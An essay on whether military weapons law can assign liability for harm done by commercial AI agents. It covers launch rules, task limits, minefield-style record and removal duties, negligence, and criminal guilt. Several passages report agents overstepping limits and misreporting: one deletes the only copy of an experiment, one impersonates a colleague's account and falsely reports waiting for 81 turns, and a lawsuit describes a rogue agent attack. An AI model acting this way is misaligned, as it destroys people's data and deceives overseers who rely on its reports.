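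As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the case. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only that the attorney general had defended the suit in his newsletter. A public-interest law group had already brought its own suit over the attack in a California court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

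No one appears to face criminal charges. The main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. Several US senators from both parties want to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced AI models when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators would have to decide what prosecutors must prove a person knew or intended in order to convict them. A law that required intent would probably not reach the people who set up OpenAI's test, but one that punished recklessness might.

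## Which military rules carry over to AI agents

In its complaint against OpenAI, California treats the decision to run a test much as the law of war treats the decision to launch a missile. Spelled out, the argument for holding a deployer to the same rule goes like this:

1. A missile crew starts a device whose later acts nobody will approve one by one.
2. Armed forces and their lawyers hold the people who launch it answerable for what they could expect it to do. Their reasons are that launching is the last decision anybody makes, that the crew can learn about the risks beforehand, and that a missile cannot have duties.
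3. The same reasons apply to a deployer that sets an AI agent to work.
4. So the deployer should answer for what it could expect the agent to do.

Armed forces have often failed to enforce the rule in the second premise. No court convicted anyone over the two Black Hawks, for example. Copying the rule would not guarantee that anybody answers for an agent's mistakes.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, offers a way to test it. In her view, an analogy is sound only if the two things share the traits that matter for the legal question, so the best comparison may change with the question. A self-driving lorry is a vehicle when the question is whether speed limits apply to it, but it may be more like a driver or an employee when the question is who pays for a car it has hit.

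She compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, and found that none of these comparisons fitted. Treating them as ordinary weapons understates how independently they act. The other comparisons overstate it, because people can rewrite a weapon's software or switch it to a mode in which an operator decides. She concluded that governments need new rules. If weapons law barely covers autonomous weapons, it will hardly cover AI agents that do jobs such as booking lorries. But by her test, a rule about missiles can still fit agents if it depends on traits they share, even if other missile rules do not.

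The test also makes it harder to pick whichever analogy is convenient. Crootof noticed that both supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons switched between comparing them to weapons and to soldiers. A company could do the same by calling an agent its tool when the agent writes something valuable and an independent party when the agent promises a customer a refund.

### A thousand tool calls

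Much of the argument depends on what a deployer can expect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a main agent starts 20 subagents and each makes 50 tool calls. Each call has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful error, such as paying the wrong firm, and the errors are independent. The expected number of errors and the chance of at least one are

$$20 \times 50 \times 0.001 = 1 \qquad 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

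If the deployer caps the total at 100 calls, the chance falls to

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

The error rate is invented, but the number of calls is realistic. *Agent Swarm*, a product page from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, advertises up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. At 4,000 calls, the same error rate gives a 98 percent chance of at least one harmful error.

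Each call will probably go well, but an error somewhere in the task is more likely than not, as with the commander's 200 launches. Crootof calls such accidents "generally inevitable but individually unforeseeable". In a negligence case, courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee this kind of harm, and seldom require them to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. So the deployer could not excuse a wrong payment by saying that nobody could have known which call would go wrong.

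This reasoning applies only if somebody measured the error rate or could have done so. The rate also covers only the kinds of error they looked for. If an agent that was supposed to compare suppliers instead broke into a supplier's server, nobody would have foreseen it from a record of the agent's wrong payments.

If a job needs 1,000 calls, the company might get around the cap by running ten tasks of 100 calls each, and the chance of an error across them would again be 63 percent. The cap helps if it leads the company to use the agent less, or if a person checks the results before starting the next hundred calls.

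The assumption of independence is the most doubtful. Subagents are often copies of a single model, and copies tend to fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When the agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no further difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer shared more errors, so the vendor may matter for some pairs of models.

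In the extreme case, all 20 subagents make the same 50 calls and always err together. That leaves only 50 independent chances of an error, so the chance of at least one falls to about 5 percent. But each accident now consists of 20 errors, so the expected number of errors is still one. The deployer could fairly say that an accident was unlikely, but the expected harm would be no smaller, and 20 wrong payments on one afternoon may be worse than 20 spread over a year.

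Correlated errors also make it less useful to have one agent check another. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) give the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If harm happens only when both are wrong, the risk is 4 percent with independent errors and 20 percent with fully shared ones. Beaumaster and Schrater also tested language models on games and tasks that required working out what a teammate wanted or knew. A weaker model was wrong 32 percent of the time and a stronger one 11 percent. The chance that three copies all misread the same teammate was 16 percent for the weaker model and still 9 percent for the stronger one. With independent errors, that 9 percent would have been 0.15 percent. A company that uses a copy of its purchasing agent to review purchases may therefore greatly overestimate how safe this is.

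Errors also cluster within a single agent's work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. One wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. In 38.5 percent of the runs with a mistake, the agent never detected it.

### The launch rule

The launch of a missile counts as the attack largely because nobody decides anything afterwards. Likewise, when nobody approves an AI agent's steps, a manager who types one sentence and gives the agent access to the company's accounts has often made the last human decision before the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues similarly that when developers build a high-risk system, its harmful act does not break the chain of liability, because that act is the risk they created.

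*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) gives the best argument against this. Injury law can usually assign responsibility if either the user controls what the system does or the developer can foresee how people will use it. Agents weaken both conditions, because the manager did not choose the agent's steps and the developer may never have heard of the company.

A deployer can foresee how often an agent will err without foreseeing each error, and it controls the agent's permissions even if it does not control each step the agent takes. It also decides whether a person must approve payments. The Lieber Institute's essay on drone swarms notes that designers decide where a human will make a decision long before the swarm flies. A company that left out the approval step cannot use its absence as an excuse.

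This reply assumes that the deployer is well informed. A naval crew has training, a manual and access to test results, but someone who asks a phone assistant to arrange a holiday has none of these. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that takes on a five-figure sponsorship commitment when the user only wanted meetings and a chance to speak at Davos. A request that general should not authorise the commitment, and the developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable if there was no spending cap or confirmation step.

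The launch rule fits organisations that choose an agent and set its permissions. With a consumer product, the firm offering the agent is more like the navy, because it has the test results and chooses the default settings.

Even a careful deployer's checks may go out of date quickly. Weapons reviewers assume that a weapon won't change significantly between review and use, which is why Crootof worried about weapons that learn in the field. An agent's maker may replace the underlying model overnight, so a company that tested its agent in March could be launching something quite different in June. The company needs notice of such changes and time to repeat its tests.

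### Limits on budget, permissions and type of task

The limits on a loitering munition have rough equivalents for agents:

| Limit on the munition | Nearest limit on an agent | How harm can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | Number of calls, running time or money | A single early call deletes a database |
| Search area | Permissions for accounts, files and recipients | The agent misuses an account that it needs |
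| Class of target | Permitted types of task | The action fits the description but not the purpose |

Limits on AI agents are in some ways easier to enforce than limits on weapons. If a deployer caps a payment tool at 100 calls, the tool can reject any further calls, and a court can later check what the cap was. A company can also set its own limits quickly, whereas governments have negotiated in Geneva for years without agreeing on a single numerical limit for autonomous weapons.

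The limits have to apply to the whole task, though. In the example with 20 subagents, a cap of 100 calls per subagent would change nothing, because each makes only 50. If each subagent started 20 more, and those also made 50 calls each, the total would rise to 21,000 calls and the expected number of harmful errors to 21. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent may be competent to use a payment account without being able to judge whether another agent should have access to it.

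A more serious problem is that budgets and call counts don't measure harm. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the run still counted as a success because the agent had built the project. Deleting the directory cost nothing and took hardly any time, and an agent that works with files often needs permission to delete some of them.

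A deployer can deal with much of this by separating reversible actions from irreversible ones. The agent might move files to a holding area freely but need approval to erase them. The ICRC's distinction between objects that are military by nature and those that are military only because of their use also helps. Reading a public price list is harmless almost anywhere, but emailing a customer is harmless only if both the message and the customer are right. Agents could do the first kind of task unsupervised for hours, but a long list of permitted actions would give little protection for the second kind.

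The duty to set limits therefore carries over well. A deployer that sets none has been careless in much the same way as a commander who launches a munition with a full tank and no search area. But agents need different limits from weapons, and a spending cap is a poor substitute for a rule about what the agent may destroy.

### Records, warnings and removal

A minelayer's duties continue because the mines remain dangerous. An agent can also leave dangers behind, such as a password that still works, a monthly payment or a subagent that is still running. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for some information. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.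 Nobody had restored the account's name by the end of the run.

The first continuing duty is to keep a record. Nian and colleagues observe that existing logs often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. *Operational Agency* quotes an earlier paper's statement that "we lack methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent". A company that cannot list its subagents would have trouble shutting them down, just as an army without a map of its minefields would have trouble clearing them.

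These records may be so long that nobody will read them. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run, and the best result was 26.8 percent for software tasks and 32.3 percent for computer use. A much smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better, so the problem may be partly solvable.

People also misread records. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs in detail. In 37 of the 88 runs that human annotators had already labelled, the model placed the original fault earlier than the step the humans considered decisive. The researchers also found 26 runs in which a content filter had crashed the main agent and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators had mostly blamed one of the other agents. A company therefore has to log the surrounding software too for an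 inquiry to be fair.

Removal is harder for agents than for mines, because the harm may already have spread to other people's systems. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restored agent may also repeat a payment that has already gone through. So a deployer needs to do more than switch the agent off, and may have to cancel orders, change passwords and phone the haulier.

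For an AI agent, warning mostly means telling the people it has contacted or paid that something went wrong. Navies can delay announcing a minefield because the announcement would help the enemy, but a company rarely has as good a reason to wait. If hackers could exploit the fault, the company might fix it before telling people. Embarrassment and the prospect of refunds do not justify a delay.

The rules for mines probably carry over better than any others, and they should be stricter for commercial AI agents than they are for mines. The easiest measure is a built-in time limit, which mine designers already use. If every permission expires when the task should be finished, a forgotten subagent becomes harmless even if nobody finds it.

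### Negligence and shared warnings

Learned Hand's formula applies to agents with little change. Suppose a harmful error in the 1,000-call task costs €2,000 on average. A person who checked the agents' planned payments after every 100 calls, at €20 per check, would catch half the errors. The ten checks would cost €200 and save an expected €1,000, so leaving them out would be negligent. If an average error cost only €200, the checks would save an expected €100, which is less than they cost, and the company could reasonably skip them.

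A deployer can do this calculation only if it roughly knows the error rate, and the agent's maker usually knows more. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, a company that runs 200 tasks has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it. A maker whose customers run a million tasks should expect about 100 reports. The maker would then know about a fault that many of its customers have not seen. McDonnell Douglas was in this position after the accidental launch from the Coontz, when a warning reached the US Navy but not the Danish navy.

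A detailed description of a fault may help an attacker, which gives makers a reason not to share warnings widely. Software companies already deal with this by telling affected customers privately and publishing the details after a fix. New versions can also make a warning outdated within weeks, but that is a reason to send it quickly rather than withhold it.

Some deployers may prefer not to know about their agents' dangers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that negligence claims against users will become more relevant as the dangers of agents become better known, because users will find it harder to call the harm unforeseeable. A company could try to keep that excuse by ignoring warnings from the agent's maker, but this should not work, because negligence also covers what a careful company would have found out. A maker could also abuse warnings by sending more than any customer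 can act on and then blaming the customer for missing the important one.

Naval inquiries have tended to blame the nearest operator, which is the main danger in borrowing from them. With an AI agent in an office, the nearest operator would be the employee who clicked "approve". It would be fair to find that employee at fault only if the screen showed what was wrong and they had time to read it. With that caution, the negligence standard carries over to AI agents, and the duty to warn falls mostly on their makers.

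### Combat immunity

The American judges in the Vincennes case had three reasons for refusing damages in combat, and all of them fit commercial agents badly.

Sailors can die if they hesitate, but a company that hesitates before giving an agent access to its payroll loses perhaps a day. Some hesitation would be useful, because Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push providers to skip expensive safety checks to be faster or cheaper.

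Compensating only the victims of negligence is also less arbitrary outside a war. A company that pays the wrong supplier is not doing so amid deliberate destruction, and it may well have the injured party's name in its records. Its purchasing staff also can't argue against punishment on the grounds that they were protecting their own lives when they made the mistake.

Cybersecurity comes closest to an exception. Suppose a hospital's security agent has a few seconds to cut off a hacker, but it disconnects the wrong machine and a patient is hurt. The hospital could argue that it was under attack and had no time to think. But in negligence cases, courts already judge conduct in an emergency by what was reasonable in the time available, so the hospital doesn't need immunity. The agent's designers also had months to consider which machines it should never disconnect.

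Combat immunity should therefore not carry over to commercial use. A narrower protection, like the defence for military contractors, might sometimes make sense for a supplier that built an agent to a customer's precise specification and warned the customer about its dangers. Even then, it would be odd if the injured person could sue neither the supplier nor the customer. The military defence has that result because the government is immune, but an ordinary customer is not.

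### Criminal guilt

A prosecutor who charges a missile crew has to prove what they intended or knew, and managers of AI agents deserve the same protection. Crootof argues that it would be unjust to convict commanders for a weapon's acts when they could neither predict those acts nor punish the weapon. Command responsibility doesn't help a prosecutor either, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and neither a missile nor a subagent can commit one.

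Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Whether a risk is justified depends on the possible harm, so the 63 percent figure alone does not prove recklessness. A 63 percent chance of sending a wrong invoice is an ordinary business risk. But if an agent orders medicine for a clinic, ignoring a far smaller chance of a fatal dose could be criminal, especially if the manager knew about the risk and a pharmacist could have checked the order in a minute.

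This leaves cases in which an agent does serious harm and nobody is guilty. Crootof's discussion of child soldiers suggests a way to reduce such cases. Recruiting or using child soldiers is itself a war crime, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that the commander foresaw what a particular child would do. She rejects the comparison with autonomous weapons because the ban exists to protect the children, and weapons need no such protection. But legislators could use the same technique for a different reason, for example by making it an offence to let an agent order dangerous drugs without a human check, whether or not anyone was hurt.

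Such an offence would be new law, and it would have to be narrow to avoid punishing people for ordinary experiments. The existing rules on criminal guilt carry over mainly as a limit on whom the state may punish, and civil damages would have to cover most of the remaining harm.

### Where agents differ from missiles

People can often stop an AI agent partway through a task, which weakens a deployer's excuse that it had no control over the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a deployer able to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably meets the legal test of control. Such a deployer is more like a crew firing a recent Harpoon missile with an abort option than a crew firing the 1977 version without one.

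Being able to stop an agent helps only if someone notices the error in time. If 20 subagents work in parallel and each call takes two seconds, they finish all 1,000 calls in 100 seconds. The deployer also can't rely on the agents to catch the error. In 72 percent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. If a company bought an agent it could not stop so that it could keep the excuse of being unable to intervene, a court could ask why it made that choice before release.

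Agents also create new subtasks and find new recipients, which weakens the analogy. A Harpoon's crew can draw a circle on a chart around everything the missile might hit, but a deployer often cannot list the firms its agent might contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that even one agent acting at machine speed is more than a responsible person can supervise, and that the person must also supervise every agent it creates. But the deployer has a weaker excuse if it could have switched delegation off or restricted the agent to approved suppliers and did not.

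A different problem arises when the agents belong to different companies. A navy has one chain of command, and one state answers to outsiders for everyone in it. If company A hires B's agent and B's agent hires C's, A may not know that C is involved. Tomašev and colleagues note that B may want to hide its supplier from A, and that A may see only B's report on C's work. A can withdraw B's permissions but cannot order C to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

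This weakens the analogy but doesn't give A much of an excuse towards the person it harmed. Military law is little help in deciding how A, B and C should share the cost, and contracts and agency law are better guides. It would be best for the injured person if the company they dealt with were responsible for the whole chain, as a state is for its forces, and then recovered the money from its suppliers. That would often require a new rule.

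The lack of a fixed target class weakens the analogy most. Before an air force launches a Harpy, its lawyers can check whether anything civilian matches the radar signals on the weapon's list, but the deployer of an AI agent cannot check everything that might count as "arranging transport". Crootof mentions dogs that Soviet trainers taught to carry explosives under German tanks in the Second World War. The trainers had practised with their own diesel tanks, and on the battlefield the dogs looked for that familiar smell instead of the German tanks, which used petrol. The trainers knew exactly which tanks they meant, and a single practice run with a captured German tank might have revealed their mistake. A deployer with an open-ended task may not know what to test, so it has to limit the agent's permissions or give it a narrower task.
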